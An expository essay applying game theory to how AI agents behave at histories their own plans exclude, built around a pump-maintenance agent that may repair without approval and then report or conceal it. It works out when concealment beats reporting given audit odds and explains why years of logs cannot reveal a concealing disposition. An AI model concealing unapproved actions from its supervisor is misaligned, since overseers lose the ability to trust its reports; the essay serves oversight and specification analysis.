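# Specifying how AI agents behave at histories their own plans make unreachable

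## Histories that an agent's own choices exclude

An excluded history is a situation that an agent cannot reach as long as it follows its own plan. Someone who plans to take the train to work will not have to choose a parking spot there, but there is usually still an answer to where they would park if they drove. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what several parties do. It matters for AI agents because their developers often care how they would behave in situations they should never bring about, such as after breaking a rule. Nobody sees that behavior if the agent follows the rule.

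### History, policy, plan and strategy

A history is the sequence of actions and observations up to a point of decision. The same history can be consistent with different states of the world, because the agent may not have observed everything that matters. In game theory, an information set is a set of positions that a player cannot tell apart, and an agent's history, as the agent knows it, identifies one such set.

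*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a policy as a function that takes any history and returns a probability distribution over actions, which specifies the agent's behaviour "in any possible situation". This includes histories that the policy itself would never lead to.

A full strategy contains a choice for every history at which the agent could have to act, including those that the agent's own earlier choices exclude. A plan contains a choice for each of these histories except the excluded ones. Usage varies, however. The textbook treatment *Sequential Games* calls a strategy a complete contingent plan and has it cover even "histories inconsistent with the plan itself", which makes it a full strategy in the sense above.

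It is a little odd to say that a player *chooses* a full strategy. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) considers a player who stops the game at once. For him, choosing a strategy would have to mean that he stops, and that if he were to go on, contrary to this plan, and his opponent went on too, he would then take a specified action. Everything after the stopping is counterfactual, and the textbook suggests that it may be better to read that part as a conjecture in the opponent's mind. Rubinstein (1991) had already objected, in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, that the usual reading of "strategy" does not fit how game theorists use the word.

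### A maintenance agent

Suppose an AI agent looks after the pumps at a waterworks, and a repair comes up that needs a supervisor's approval. The agent can choose Ask, which is worth 3 to it and ends the matter, or Proceed, which means doing the repair without approval. After Proceed, it chooses again. Report, which means telling the supervisor, is worth 1. Conceal is worth 2 if no audit has taken place and −4 if one has. The agent never sees whether there was an audit and knows only that the probability of one is q.

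Conceal is therefore worth 2(1 − q) − 4q = 2 − 6q, which exceeds the 1 from Report exactly when q is below 1/6.

| Probability of an audit (q) | Ask | Proceed, then Report | Proceed, then Conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1/6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

Ask is best in every row. Even with no audits at all, the most the agent can get by proceeding is 2.

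One might wonder whether q is still the right number once the agent has done something it had no intention of doing. In this example it is. Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, gives the general reason: where a player could have reached a position by changing nothing but his own strategy, and he remembers his own moves, the relative likelihood of the various things that may have happened depends only on how everyone else behaves. The agent's lapse tells it nothing about the auditor. (If auditors visit more often after unapproved repairs, then q is simply the rate of audits after unapproved repairs.)

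The designer of this agent wants it to follow the strategy "Ask; if you have proceeded, Report". An agent following "Ask; if you have proceeded, Conceal" would send the same request and also earn 3, whatever q is and whatever anyone else does. Game theorists call two such strategies realization-equivalent. The designer could read ten years of logs in which the agent always asked and still not know which of the two agents was running the pumps. At q = 0.1, the designer's strategy also conflicts with the agent's incentives. An agent that had proceeded and then recalculated its payoffs would conceal, because concealing earns 1.4 and reporting earns 1.

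### Four ways for a history to be out of reach

The agent's own choice makes the position after Proceed unreachable. In *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness*, Schipper (2023) says that a player's strategy excludes an information set if no strategies of the other players, combined with it, lead there. No supervisor, auditor or burst pipe can put an asking agent in the position of having proceeded. *Sequential Games* gives an equivalent test that is easier to apply. A strategy excludes a history if, at any earlier point in that history, it picks a different action from the one the history contains. Here that happens at the first step, where the agent asks instead of proceeding.

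An agent's plan may allow a history to which the agent gives probability zero because of its beliefs about others. Such a history is quite different from one that the plan excludes. For example, an agent might ask its supervisor a question, be certain of an answer within the hour, and hear nothing. *Sequential Games* describes a game in which a referee puts a dollar on the table and the first player either takes it, ending the game, or leaves it. If he leaves it, the referee adds another dollar and the second player faces the same choice, and so on. Suppose the second player is sure that the first will take the dollar, but the first leaves it. The second player now has to form new beliefs about the first, and he can't use the ordinary rule for conditional probabilities because he would have to divide by zero. But he has not departed from his own plan, and that plan would be defective if it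 didn't specify what he does at this position, whereas a plan can omit the histories it excludes without being defective.

Probability zero is thus a poor test for exclusion. An agent that is sure it will ask gives probability zero to having proceeded, but it can also give probability zero to histories that it is sure others will not bring about. The agent's own strategy excludes a history only if no behaviour by the others could have led there with that strategy held fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) draws a related distinction between a player who learns that she herself did not choose rationally and one who learns that others did not. Milchtaich notes that where players have a continuum of moves, they may be certain to reach a position of probability zero even though everybody keeps to their strategies. For example, a pressure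 gauge that can show any real number will always show one whose exact value had probability zero.

The rules make some sequences of actions impossible. In the waterworks example, "Ask, then Conceal" is not a history, because asking ends the matter. If engineers fit the pump with a lock that opens only to an approval code, Proceed is no longer an available action, so no history begins with it and even a full strategy has nothing to assign there. Such a lock is probably the best option where a designer can have one, though it changes the problem rather than solving it. If the lock can fail, the designer's description of the rules was not quite accurate, and the position after Proceed is possible after all.

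The remaining case is a history that the agent has never conceived of. Schipper studies games in which players may be unaware that some actions exist, as well as lacking information, and he distinguishes an action that a player does not have from one of which the player is unaware. His introductory example has two players, Rowena and Colin. Rowena opens with one of two moves, and then both act at once. In the first version, one of her openings leaves Colin two actions rather than three. In the second version, the same opening leaves him unaware that the third action exists, for himself or for her. Schipper then eliminates, round by round, the strategies that no belief of the right kind would support. In the first version, both of Colin's actions after that opening survive, and so do both of Rowena's openings. In the second, only one of Colin's actions survives, because the other is always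 worse in the smaller game he has in mind. Rowena can anticipate this, so her only sensible opening is the one that leaves him unaware of the third action.

A designer cannot usefully ask an agent in advance about histories it has not conceived of. Schipper reads a strategy as a list of answers to hypothetical questions about what the player would do, and says that the modeller supplies the answer for any position the player is unaware of. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, conclude that under unawareness a strategy cannot be a plan of action made beforehand. The maintenance agent, by contrast, knows what Proceed is and could say now what it would do afterwards, truthfully or not.

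### Improbable is not the same as unreachable

So far the agent has chosen Ask with certainty, but many real policies randomize among actions. A language model produces text by sampling from a probability distribution over tokens (words or pieces of words), and ordinarily every token has a positive probability. Game theorists call a strategy completely mixed if it gives positive probability to every action at every information set, and such a strategy excludes no histories. Strictly speaking, an agent built on a language model may therefore have no excluded histories, unless its operator cuts off the least likely tokens before sampling, as many do.

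This matters less than it may seem. If the maintenance agent proceeds without approval once in a million tasks, it will hardly ever have to choose whether to report or conceal having done so, and its designer will learn almost nothing about that choice from watching it. If copies of the agent handle ten million tasks a year, the choice will still arise about ten times a year. The strict notion is the limiting case and simplifies the reasoning. For learned policies, the practical concern is histories that the policy makes very rare.

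### How an agent gets there anyway

An agent that chooses Ask outright can still end up at a history that follows Proceed. The formal theory allows for this, mostly in footnotes. To work out what to believe after a departure from strategy, Milchtaich assigns the departing action probability 1, which he says means only that the player took the action, not that the player meant to. Schipper evaluates a strategy at an information set by supposing that the player's own past actions led there, even if the strategy prescribes different ones. Neither needs to explain how the departure happened, but a designer does because departures can have different causes.

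The simplest way for an agent to reach a history its own plan excludes is by making a mistake in carrying out the plan. For example, the agent might mean to send a request but call the wrong tool and run a repair instead, or its script might time out and run the repair by default. In both cases, the agent's own action caused the repair.

A second possibility is that the record is wrong. Someone or something has altered the notes the agent keeps between sessions, so that they now show an unapproved repair that never took place. Game theorists usually rule this out by assuming perfect recall. Foo and Schipper describe this as a requirement that the player's experience (the sequence of her information sets and the actions she took there) be the same at every position she considers possible. They find that this is not enough in games with unawareness, where a player who cannot otherwise explain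 how she got where she is may "make up" past events that would account for it. To exclude such delusions they need a further condition, which an engineer cannot impose on an agent just by writing it down.

An agent may also inherit work from another agent that proceeded without approval, when it would have asked. Or the operator may replace the underlying model in the middle of a task, so that the new model receives a transcript in which "its" earlier turns include the unapproved repair. Whether these histories count as excluded depends on what counts as the agent. If the predecessor is a different agent, then its Proceed is an action by someone else, the successor's own choices allow the position, and the successor's plan should cover it. If the agent is the whole deployed system under its present policy, the history is excluded in the full sense. I doubt that there is a fact of the matter,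 but a designer has to pick one reading before writing any instructions.

Finally, the agent may be in this position because it is being tested. Evaluators write a transcript in which the agent has already proceeded, give it to the agent, and observe what the agent does next.

These situations call for different conduct. After a real slip, Report is a confession, but after a forged entry in the notes, it would tell the supervisor about a repair that nobody made. Because a policy depends only on the history, it must give the same action probabilities in all of these situations if their transcripts are identical. A designer who wants the agent to treat a slip and a forgery differently has to ensure that something in the history distinguishes them.

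The designer's instruction had two parts, "Ask" and "if you have proceeded, Report". The payoffs are enough to make the agent Ask at every value of q. But when the agent chooses between Ask and Proceed, they give it no reason to plan for or against reporting after Proceed, since it expects 3 either way. The agent's beliefs about the audit, a written rule, or the training that produced the policy might determine what it does after Proceed, but it is not obvious that any of these can.

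## Plans of action and full strategies

The maintenance agent has two information sets, one at the start and one after Proceed. A full strategy picks one of two actions at each, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 full strategies. A plan is a full strategy without the entries for information sets that the strategy itself makes unreachable. The two strategies that begin with Proceed keep both entries, so they give two different plans. The two that begin with Ask lose their second entry, so they give the same plan, "Ask". There are therefore three plans.

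| Full strategy | Plan | Payoff without an audit | Payoff with an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask; if you have proceeded, Report | Ask | 3 | 3 |
| Ask; if you have proceeded, Conceal | Ask | 3 | 3 |
| Proceed, then Report | Proceed, then Report | 1 | 1 |
| Proceed, then Conceal | Proceed, then Conceal | 2 | −4 |

In longer tasks, full strategies far outnumber plans. Suppose a job has ten stages, and at each stage the agent can either ask, which ends the job, or carry on. The agent has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full strategies but only eleven plans, because a plan specifies only the stage at which the agent asks, if it ever does. The plan of asking at the first stage corresponds to 512 full strategies, which differ only in what the agent would do at the nine stages it never reaches.

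Game theorists also call a plan a reduced strategy. *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games* (Battigalli, Catonini and Manili, 2021) equivalently defines a reduced strategy as the class of all full strategies that share a plan. The paper's main example has two players, Isa and Joe. Isa chooses Left or Right while Joe chooses Quit or Continue. If Joe continues, Isa sees this and moves again, across or down. She has three information sets and so eight full strategies, but only four reduced ones, because each opening move excludes one of her two later information sets. Even if Isa is sure that Joe will quit, a plan such as "Right, then down" includes her move in case he continues. "Right" alone would be only a partial strategy, which she would have to complete if Joe continued.

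### Kuhn's equivalence

Two full strategies are behaviourally equivalent if they allow the same information sets and choose the same action at each of them. They are realization-equivalent if they lead to the same course of events against every behaviour of the other players. We check the first by reading the strategies and the second by running them. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two relations coincide. Battigalli, Catonini and Manili state the result for games without chance moves, so the auditor in the maintenance example has to count as another player, who either audits or doesn't.

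The proof first shows that two behaviourally equivalent strategies lead to the same course of events when everyone else's strategies are fixed. Whenever the agent has to move, it is at an information set that its strategy allows. The two strategies agree there, so the agent makes the same move under both. The others then see the same history and respond in the same way.

For the converse, suppose that the strategies are not behaviourally equivalent. If one allows an information set that the other excludes, then some behaviour of the others leads the first strategy to that set but cannot lead the second there, so the courses of events differ. If both allow the same information sets, they must choose different actions at one of them. Some behaviour of the others leads the first strategy there. Against that behaviour, the second strategy either doesn't reach the same position or reaches it and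 takes a different action, so the courses of events again differ. In either case, the strategies are not realization-equivalent.

This is why the designer cannot tell from ten years of logs whether the agent would report or conceal, and experiments on the supervisor or the auditor would not settle it either. To find out, the designer has to put the agent at the position after Proceed without relying on the agent's own choice, or wait for a slip.

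Battigalli, Catonini and Manili add that the other players don't need to distinguish between plans of action and full strategies. To work out the consequences of his own moves, Joe needs only the probabilities of Isa's reduced strategies. The same is true of a supervisor who wants to know how many requests to expect, as long as the agent carries out its strategy without error. A designer who is worried about errors needs the full strategy, because an error can lead to a history that the agent's own plan rules out.

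A designer with many agents might hope to do better by pooling their records. Another theorem of Kuhn's, on randomization, is useful here. An agent could draw a full strategy at random before it begins, or randomize afresh at each history. Battigalli (2026), in *Rational Planning in Multistage Games*, gives the rules for converting one into the other without changing the probability of any course of events. He suggests thinking of the initial draw as the mix of strategies in a population. Among the agents whose strategies allow a given history, the frequency of an action there is then the share whose strategies choose it.

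Suppose 1,000 waterworks each run an agent, and 990 of the agents ask for approval before making a repair while ten proceed without it. If three of the ten conceal what they did, the frequency of concealment after an unapproved repair is 30%. This calculation leaves out the other 990 agents, and all or none of them might conceal if they made an unapproved repair. If every agent asks, the frequency is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The pooled frequency therefore describes only the agents that proceed, and applying it to those that ask requires a further assumption.

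### Why maximizing from the start cannot decide

Let u(s, b) be the agent's payoff when it follows the full strategy s and the others behave according to b, and let μ(b) be the probability the agent initially assigns to b. The expected payoff of s is the sum of μ(b)u(s, b) over all b. If s and t are realization-equivalent, they lead to the same events under each b, so u(s, b) = u(t, b) for each b, and s and t have the same expected payoff for any μ.

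Battigalli and colleagues observe that the same holds at every later information set that the strategies allow. An agent that keeps to its plan can therefore recalculate repeatedly without finding a reason to prefer one strategy to the other.

Increasing the penalty for concealing does not break the tie either. If the designer changes the payoff for concealing under audit from −4 to −4,000, the plan "Proceed, then Conceal" becomes much worse, but both asking strategies are still worth 3. The larger penalty would matter only to an agent that had already proceeded and was deciding what to do next. This assumes that payoffs depend only on what happens. Preferences that also depend on what the agent would have done can break the tie.

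### Planning forward and folding back

Whether an agent has a full strategy or just a plan depends on the direction in which it plans. An agent that plans forward compares whole courses of action by their expected payoffs. It doesn't need to work out what it would do at histories that a course excludes, so it ends up with just a plan. At q = 0.1, the maintenance agent compares three courses, worth 3, 1 and 1.4, and picks Ask.

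An agent that plans backward begins with its last decisions. It then treats its answers there as predictions about itself when it considers the earlier ones. Battigalli sets out this procedure, which game theorists call folding back, as an algorithm:

1. The value of a completed course of events is its payoff.
2. The value of an action is the average value of the histories it can lead to, weighted by the probabilities that the agent gives to the others' moves.
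3. The value of a history is the value of the best action there.

The agent computes these values from the end of the game towards the start and records the best action at each history. At q = 0.1, Report is worth 1 and Conceal 1.4, so the agent records Conceal and values the position after Proceed at 1.4. At the start, Ask is worth 3 and Proceed 1.4, so it records Ask. The output is the full strategy "Ask; if you have proceeded, Conceal".

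Folding back thus fills in the entry that maximizing from the start leaves open, but at this q it fills in the action that the designer didn't want. At q = 0.5 it would fill in Report. At exactly 1/6 the actions tie and the algorithm allows either. (A strategy that is best at every history, excluded ones included, is sequentially optimal.)

Battigalli and colleagues prove that forward planning and folding back support the same observable behaviour, provided that the agent updates its beliefs consistently. Folding back requires the agent to anticipate what it would believe and choose at every history, including those it regards as impossible. In his slides, Battigalli calls the result a kind of "intra-personal equilibrium" and justifies it by assuming that the player is introspective enough to predict his own behaviour. Forward planning requires less self-knowledge and doesn't need a complete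 plan. If Isa is certain that Joe will quit, she can plan only to choose Right. If he then continues, she forms a new belief and perhaps goes down. "Right, then down" accurately describes her behaviour, although she never planned that full sequence.

Programs that search trees of possible moves are the obvious candidates for folding back, but even they tend to skip branches that cannot affect the decision. The maintenance agent can get at most 2 after Proceed, which is less than the 3 it gets from Ask. A search program given this bound would choose Ask without comparing Report with Conceal. Skipping branches helps make search practical, but it can leave out the comparison that a designer worried about lapses would want to see.

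### What the extra entry describes

An asking agent's full strategy includes an entry for the position after Proceed, and game theorists disagree about what kind of fact that entry records. A deployed program is a good test of their answers because it returns some output for every input it accepts.

Rubinstein holds that a strategy in equilibrium (a situation in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone) describes both the player's plan of action and the considerations that make that plan optimal. According to Battigalli and colleagues, Osborne and Rubinstein's 1994 textbook treats the part of a strategy that covers excluded histories as what the other players expect. On this reading, "if you have proceeded, Report" describes what the supervisor expects of the agent. Such expectations can matter because a supervisor who expects concealment may order more audits.

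However, there may be no single expectation to record. *Rational play in games* (Bonanno, 2021) discusses a three-player game in which each of the first two players can hand the move to the third, who then chooses L or R without knowing which of them handed it to her. The first player keeps the move from her because he believes she would choose L, and the second because he believes she would choose R. Neither learns anything that contradicts his belief. The third player is best off if nobody hands her the move, and Bonanno cites Joseph Greenberg's remark that she would refuse to say what she would do.

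At the waterworks, a supervisor could likewise be sure that the agent would report while an auditor was sure that it would conceal, and years of approved repairs would leave both confident. If the program is deterministic, one of them is wrong. Their expectations are beliefs about the program, and its output determines which is true. A designer who asks what the agent would do wants to know that output, which people's expectations would not provide.

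Another proposal treats the entry as the agent's prediction about itself. Battigalli, Di Tillio and Samet (2012), in *Strategies and interactive beliefs in dynamic games*, argue that players do not hand their moves over to devices that mechanically execute a strategy, so a player's plan can only be a belief about her own behaviour. They separate two requirements that the usual notion of rationality combines. Rational planning concerns only beliefs, and requires the player to expect that she will choose optimally at each of her histories, given what she believes about others. Material consistency requires that she never take an action her plan ruled out, but it applies only to histories that actually occur. An agent that asks for approval every time could therefore be materially consistent and sincerely predict that it would report at a history it never reaches, even though it would in fact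 conceal there.

This reading also fits awkwardly with the moment of choice. Bonanno (2018), in *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games*, follows philosophers who hold that an agent cannot predict its choice while it is deliberating about it. It can predict later choices, which Itzhak Gilboa suggests treating as the choices of a different agent. So while the maintenance agent is deciding between Ask and Proceed, it can sensibly predict its later choice between Report and Conceal, and that prediction helps it evaluate Proceed. The history after Proceed becomes excluded only when the agent settles on Ask, after it has already used the prediction.

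The premise about mechanical devices fails for deployed software, because the program is such a device and the designer delegates the moves to it by deploying it. Some programs also make predictions about themselves. A language model, for example, will answer if someone asks what it would do after an unapproved repair. Its answer and its behavior after an actual unapproved repair are outputs on different inputs, and the definition of a policy doesn't require them to agree. A simple controller still does something after Proceed, even though it makes no predictions.

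Much of the literature treats the entry as an objective disposition, a fact about what the player would really do, but it is hard to say which fact. Bonanno quotes Joseph Halpern, who asked in 2001 what it means to say that a player would take a certain action at a history her own strategy rules out. It might mean that she would take it whatever she believed, or that she would take it given her present beliefs. Halpern preferred to say that, of the situations where the history occurs, she takes it in the one closest to the actual situation. For human players, it is hard to determine which situation is closest. Bonanno points out that in the three-player game both L and R could be rational, and we have no way to tell which one the third player chooses in the nearest world where she has to move.

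It is much easier to specify what an agent would do at a history its own plan makes unreachable if the agent is a program. An engineer can copy the program, supply the history as input and read off the output, or the probabilities if the program samples. Whatever the program "believes" after that history is already part of how it computes the output. The English question "What would it do if it had proceeded?" is still vague, because it covers many inputs, with different repairs, error messages and notes from earlier sessions. The program may report on some of these inputs and conceal on others. Its disposition is definite for each complete history but may be quite irregular across them.

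Even when the disposition is clear, the "if" used to describe it can be ambiguous. Robert Stalnaker, whom Bonanno also quotes, distinguished a causal "if" from an epistemic one. A supervisor may be right that the agent would report if it had proceeded, in the causal sense that this is how the program works. But if she learns that the agent *has* proceeded, she shouldn't necessarily expect a report. The news is evidence that the program is not the one she thought she had, and if it doesn't handle approval as she expected, it may not handle reporting as she expected either.

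Bonanno himself proposes leaving the entry out. In his models, a state of the world specifies what the players actually do and what they believe when they have to move, including what they think would follow from each available action. It does not specify what a player would do at a history that doesn't occur. He motivates this with a game from Andrés Perea's work in which the first player either stops at once or enters a second stage with the other player. One standard line of reasoning is based only on what is rational from the second stage onwards. Another starts from what the opening move reveals about the first player's intentions. Both predict that the first player stops at once, but they differ on what the second player would have done otherwise. Bonanno questions why this difference needs to be settled if the aim is to predict play.

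He considers the reply that players may make mistakes but rejects it, arguing that a theory of rational play should not rest on the possibility of mistakes. That seems fair for such a theory, but a designer has to deal with whatever the agent does after a mistake. A model that leaves out this behavior omits something the designer could find out by running the program.

A deployed program therefore has a full strategy in the sense of an objective disposition, at least on the inputs it accepts. (If an input is too long or crashes the program, the surrounding system determines what happens next.) But the program can have that strategy without anyone having chosen it. Suppose a programmer writes the rule "request approval before any repair" and adds a catch-all rule that marks the job as complete and goes on to the next if no other rule applies. After an unapproved repair, no other rule applies,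 so the program marks the job as complete without reporting the repair. Its full strategy is "Ask; if you have proceeded, Conceal". The programmer never considered this case, and the program's output did not depend on the audit probability or on a prediction of its own behavior.

Another program might store no entry for the position and instead recompute the best action whenever it has to move. It also has a full strategy, but its action after Proceed depends on the probability it then assigns to an audit. Engineers can find the first program's strategy by reading its rules, but to find the second's they need to know what probability it would assign to an audit after taking an action to which it had given probability zero.

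## Beliefs conditional on events of probability zero

An agent that recomputes its best action whenever it has to move needs a belief at every history where it might find itself. For the maintenance agent after Proceed, this is easy: it keeps the audit probability q, because its own lapse told it nothing about the auditor. (It may also have beliefs about its own conduct, in which proceeding had probability zero, but its payoffs now depend on the auditor.)

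The problem is harder when somebody else surprises the agent. Suppose that after Proceed the agent can see whether anyone has opened the repair log. It was certain that nobody would, but somebody has, and it could have been an auditor or a night technician. Only the auditor's visit counts as an audit, so the agent still does better to conceal if the probability that it was the auditor is below 1/6, and to report if it is above.

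### Dividing by zero

The probability of E given D is usually defined as the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of D. Here D is "somebody opened the log", which had probability zero. If E is "the auditor opened the log", it can occur only if D does, so it had probability zero too, and the ratio is 0/0. Multiplying both sides of the definition by the probability of D gives 0 = x × 0, where x is the conditional probability, and this holds for every x.

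If we replace zero with a very small number, the answer depends on how small each probability is compared with the others. Suppose the agent gives the auditor probability ε and the technician 10ε. However small ε is, the auditor's share of the total is 1/11, and the agent conceals. If the technician gets 3ε instead, the auditor's share is 1/4, and the agent reports. If the technician gets ε and the auditor ε², the auditor's share approaches zero as ε does. In all three cases, the probability of an unopened log approaches 1 as ε approaches zero, so the agent's initial certainty that the log would stay unopened is compatible with any answer.

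The exact reading of a pressure gauge is also evidence of probability zero. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* defends an updating rule for many cases of this kind, based on Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability, and proves that it is the only rule that avoids a sure loss in these cases. Kolmogorov's theory treats the conditional probability as a function of the reading and requires that its average over all readings equal the unconditional probability. Changing the function on any set of readings with total probability zero does not affect this average. The theory therefore does not help with the repair log, because the agent gave probability zero to everything except an unopened log.

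### Conditional probability systems

The alternative is to stop deriving conditional beliefs from unconditional ones. De Vito (2023), in *Complete conditional type structures*, gives a general definition that goes back to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi (1955). Take a set of possibilities and a collection of nonempty events, the conditioning events. A conditional probability system, or CPS, has a separate probability measure μ(·|C) for each conditioning event C, and these measures satisfy two conditions:

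1. The probability of C given C is 1.
2. If E lies inside D and D lies inside C, where C and D are conditioning events, then μ(E|C) = μ(E|D) × μ(D|C).

The second condition is the chain rule. If D has positive probability given C, we can divide by μ(D|C) and recover the ratio formula. If D has probability zero given C, both sides are zero and the rule does not constrain μ(E|D). For the repair log, two valid CPSs can both give probability 1 to "nobody opens it" at the start, yet given that somebody has opened it, one gives the auditor probability 1/11 and the other gives 1/4.

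How much the chain rule restricts beliefs depends on which events are in the collection. For an agent in a game, the natural collection contains the events that its information sets can reveal about the others. A complete CPS has a measure for every nonempty event, including events that no observation could reveal on their own. With four possibilities, there are 15 nonempty events. The chain rule applies to every pair of nested events, and each added event creates more pairs. Catonini and Lanzani (2022), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, credit Roger Myerson (1986) with introducing complete CPSs into the analysis of games, and Battigalli and colleagues also name Battigalli (1996) as an early user.

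### Three degrees of consistency

Battigalli and colleagues compare three requirements on a player's beliefs about others, each at least as strict as the one before.

Forward consistency requires an agent to condition its beliefs on each new observation along a course of events, provided it gave that observation positive probability. After an observation of probability zero, the agent can adopt any belief that fits what it has seen, but it must update from that belief afterwards. This requirement alone determines q after Proceed.

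Standard consistency requires the beliefs to come from a CPS whose conditioning events are the things the agent's information sets reveal about others. A CPS has only one measure for each event, so the agent must have the same beliefs at any two information sets that reveal the same thing about others, whatever it did to get there. In the earlier example, Isa chooses Left or Right while Joe chooses whether to continue, and she is certain that he will quit. If he continues, she learns the same thing about him whichever way she went. Forward consistency still lets her expect different next moves from him after Left and after Right, while standard consistency does not. Battigalli and colleagues don't consider such differing beliefs irrational, since a player who never asked herself what she would believe after a surprise has had no occasion to compare the two cases.

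These two requirements are fairly similar. In games where everyone observes all past actions, standard consistency amounts to forward consistency plus the condition that a player's beliefs about others must not depend on the action she has just taken. This condition has no effect if only one player moves at a time. When Isa moves alone, she learns nothing new about Joe, so ordinary updating leaves her beliefs about him unchanged.

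Complete consistency requires the beliefs to come from a complete CPS. This can exclude more, even where only one player moves at a time. Suppose an agent can ask its supervisor a question by e-mail or by phone and is certain that she would answer either. If she didn't answer, she could be on holiday or overworked. A filter could also have caught the e-mail, or her phone could be broken if the agent called. The agent would be certain that she is on holiday after an unanswered e-mail, but certain that she is overworked after an unanswered call.

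Standard consistency allows these beliefs because neither list of explanations contains the other, so the chain rule does not connect them. A complete CPS rules them out because it also has a belief given "she is on holiday or overworked", an event inside both lists. Being certain of "holiday" given the first list makes "holiday" certain given that event, but being certain of "overworked" given the second list makes "overworked" certain instead. Battigalli and colleagues construct a game with the same structure.

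### A cycle among three faults

Their other example of this gap is a cycle, which we can easily adapt to the waterworks. A pump has a faulty valve, a faulty motor, a faulty seal, or no fault. The agent has time for only one of three tests. The first lights a lamp if the fault is in the valve or the motor, the second if it is in the motor or the seal, and the third if it is in the valve or the seal. The lamp doesn't show which of the two parts is faulty. The agent is certain that the pump is sound, so it expects the lamp to stay dark and the job to end there, whichever test it runs.

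Suppose the agent would consider the valve twice as likely as the motor to be at fault if the lamp came on in the first test, and the motor twice as likely as the seal if the lamp came on in the second. (The original example requires only that each favoured possibility have a probability above one half.) The question is what the agent may believe if the lamp comes on in the third test.

Forward consistency does not constrain the agent's belief, because the lamp had probability zero in every test. Standard consistency does not constrain it either. The events "valve or motor", "motor or seal" and "valve or seal" overlap, but none contains another. All three lie inside the event that contains all four possibilities, but the agent gave each of them probability zero conditional on that event, so the chain rule does not limit the belief and the agent can favour the seal.

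A complete CPS also contains a belief given "there is some fault". Let v, m and s be the probabilities of valve, motor and seal in that belief. The chain rule connects it with the belief after the first test, so v = 2/3 × (v + m), which gives v = 2m. The second test likewise gives m = 2s. The three probabilities add up to 1, so they are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. For the third test, the probability x of the valve must satisfy 4/7 = x × 5/7, so x = 4/5. The odds of valve to seal must therefore be 4:1, and the belief cannot favour the seal.

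| Lamp comes on in | Beliefs from a complete CPS | Beliefs that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Valve–motor test | Valve 2/3, motor 1/3 | Valve 2/3, motor 1/3 |
| Motor–seal test | Motor 2/3, seal 1/3 | Motor 2/3, seal 1/3 |
| Valve–seal test | Valve 4/5, seal 1/5 | Valve 1/3, seal 2/3 |

Each of these three histories follows a different choice by the agent. If it plans to run the valve–motor test, it cannot see the lamp light up in either of the other tests, whatever is wrong with the pump. No plan can lead to more than one of the three histories, so nobody could discover the cycle by watching an agent that keeps to one plan. An engineer would have to run the program on all three histories to find it.

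The engineer would need a way to recognize incoherent beliefs. One check compares the odds between two possibilities at every pair of histories where both possibilities remain open and at least one of them has positive probability. Under a complete CPS, these odds must agree. The check catches the agent that explains a silent e-mail by a holiday and a silent call by overwork, but it misses the cycle, because each pair of faults remains open together after only one test.

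Catonini (2022), whose result Battigalli and colleagues report, found a test that detects both. It compares two possibilities x and y with a generalized odds ratio, which multiplies the odds of x to some third possibility at one history by the odds of that third possibility to y at another. The chain can be longer, as long as it never multiplies zero by infinity. Beliefs are completely consistent exactly when every chain from x to y gives the same number. In the cycle, the direct odds of valve to seal are 1/2, but the chain through the motor gives 2 × 2 = 4.

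Catonini and Lanzani extend the coherence test to evidence that is likelier under some possibilities than under others. Suppose that operators choose the tests instead of the agent, and that they ask for the valve–seal test eight times as often when the seal is faulty as when the valve is. Their request is then evidence about the fault. An agent that starts with odds of 4:1 for the valve, hears of the test and sees the lamp should end up at 4:8, or 2:1 for the seal. The extended coherence test multiplies the valve's odds of 1/2 by 8 to undo the effect of this evidence, which gives 4 again. If the other two tests carry no such information, the beliefs that looked like a cycle are coherent. An engineer therefore has to know how the agent reached each history before calling its beliefs incoherent. The agent could also be wrong about how it got there, and would then form a real cycle out of a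 single coherent starting belief.

### Very small probabilities and ordered theories

An equivalent description of complete consistency makes the problem with the cycle easier to see. Beliefs are completely consistent exactly when they can be reached as limits by giving every possibility a positive probability, updating in the ordinary way, and then letting some of the probabilities shrink towards zero. Formally, there is a sequence of strictly positive distributions ν₁, ν₂, … such that the belief in x at any history is the limit of νₙ(x)/νₙ(D), where D is what the history reveals about others.

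For the pump, let νₙ assign probability 4/n to a valve fault, 2/n to a motor fault, 1/n to a seal fault and the remaining 1 − 7/n to a sound pump, for n above 7. At n = 1,000 these are 0.004, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.993. As n grows, the agent approaches certainty that the pump is sound, while the odds among the faults stay at 4:2:1. No such sequence produces the cycle, because under each νₙ the odds of valve to seal equal the odds of valve to motor times the odds of motor to seal. If the latter two both approach 2, the odds of valve to seal must approach 4.

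A complete CPS sorts the possibilities into layers, each infinitely more likely than the next. Battigalli and colleagues recover it from probabilities that shrink at different rates, giving successive layers weights proportional to 1, 1/n, 1/n² and so on as n grows. Catonini and Lanzani describe the same structure as a list of theories in order of priority, where each possibility has positive probability in exactly one theory. The agent updates from the first theory that can explain the evidence. In the pump example, the first theory is that nothing is wrong, and the second gives the three faults odds of 4:2:1.

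Game theorists have used vanishing probabilities since Reinhard Selten's 1975 work on the "trembling hand", in which players make mistakes with small probability. In two-player games, complete consistency is equivalent to a single-player version of the condition that David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. The small probabilities here are part of the agent's beliefs about others, although a designer can also make the agent itself err at random.

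### Along a single plan

Complete consistency adds nothing to forward consistency among the histories that a single plan allows. If the same behaviour by others is compatible with two such histories, both lie on one course of events, since the agent follows the same plan in each, and one comes after the other. Otherwise, the others must have behaved differently. What the histories reveal about others is therefore either nested or mutually exclusive. Battigalli and colleagues call a collection of events with this property, together with the event that contains everything, an event tree. Forward consistency already imposes the chain rule on the nested events, and the rule does not connect exclusive ones.

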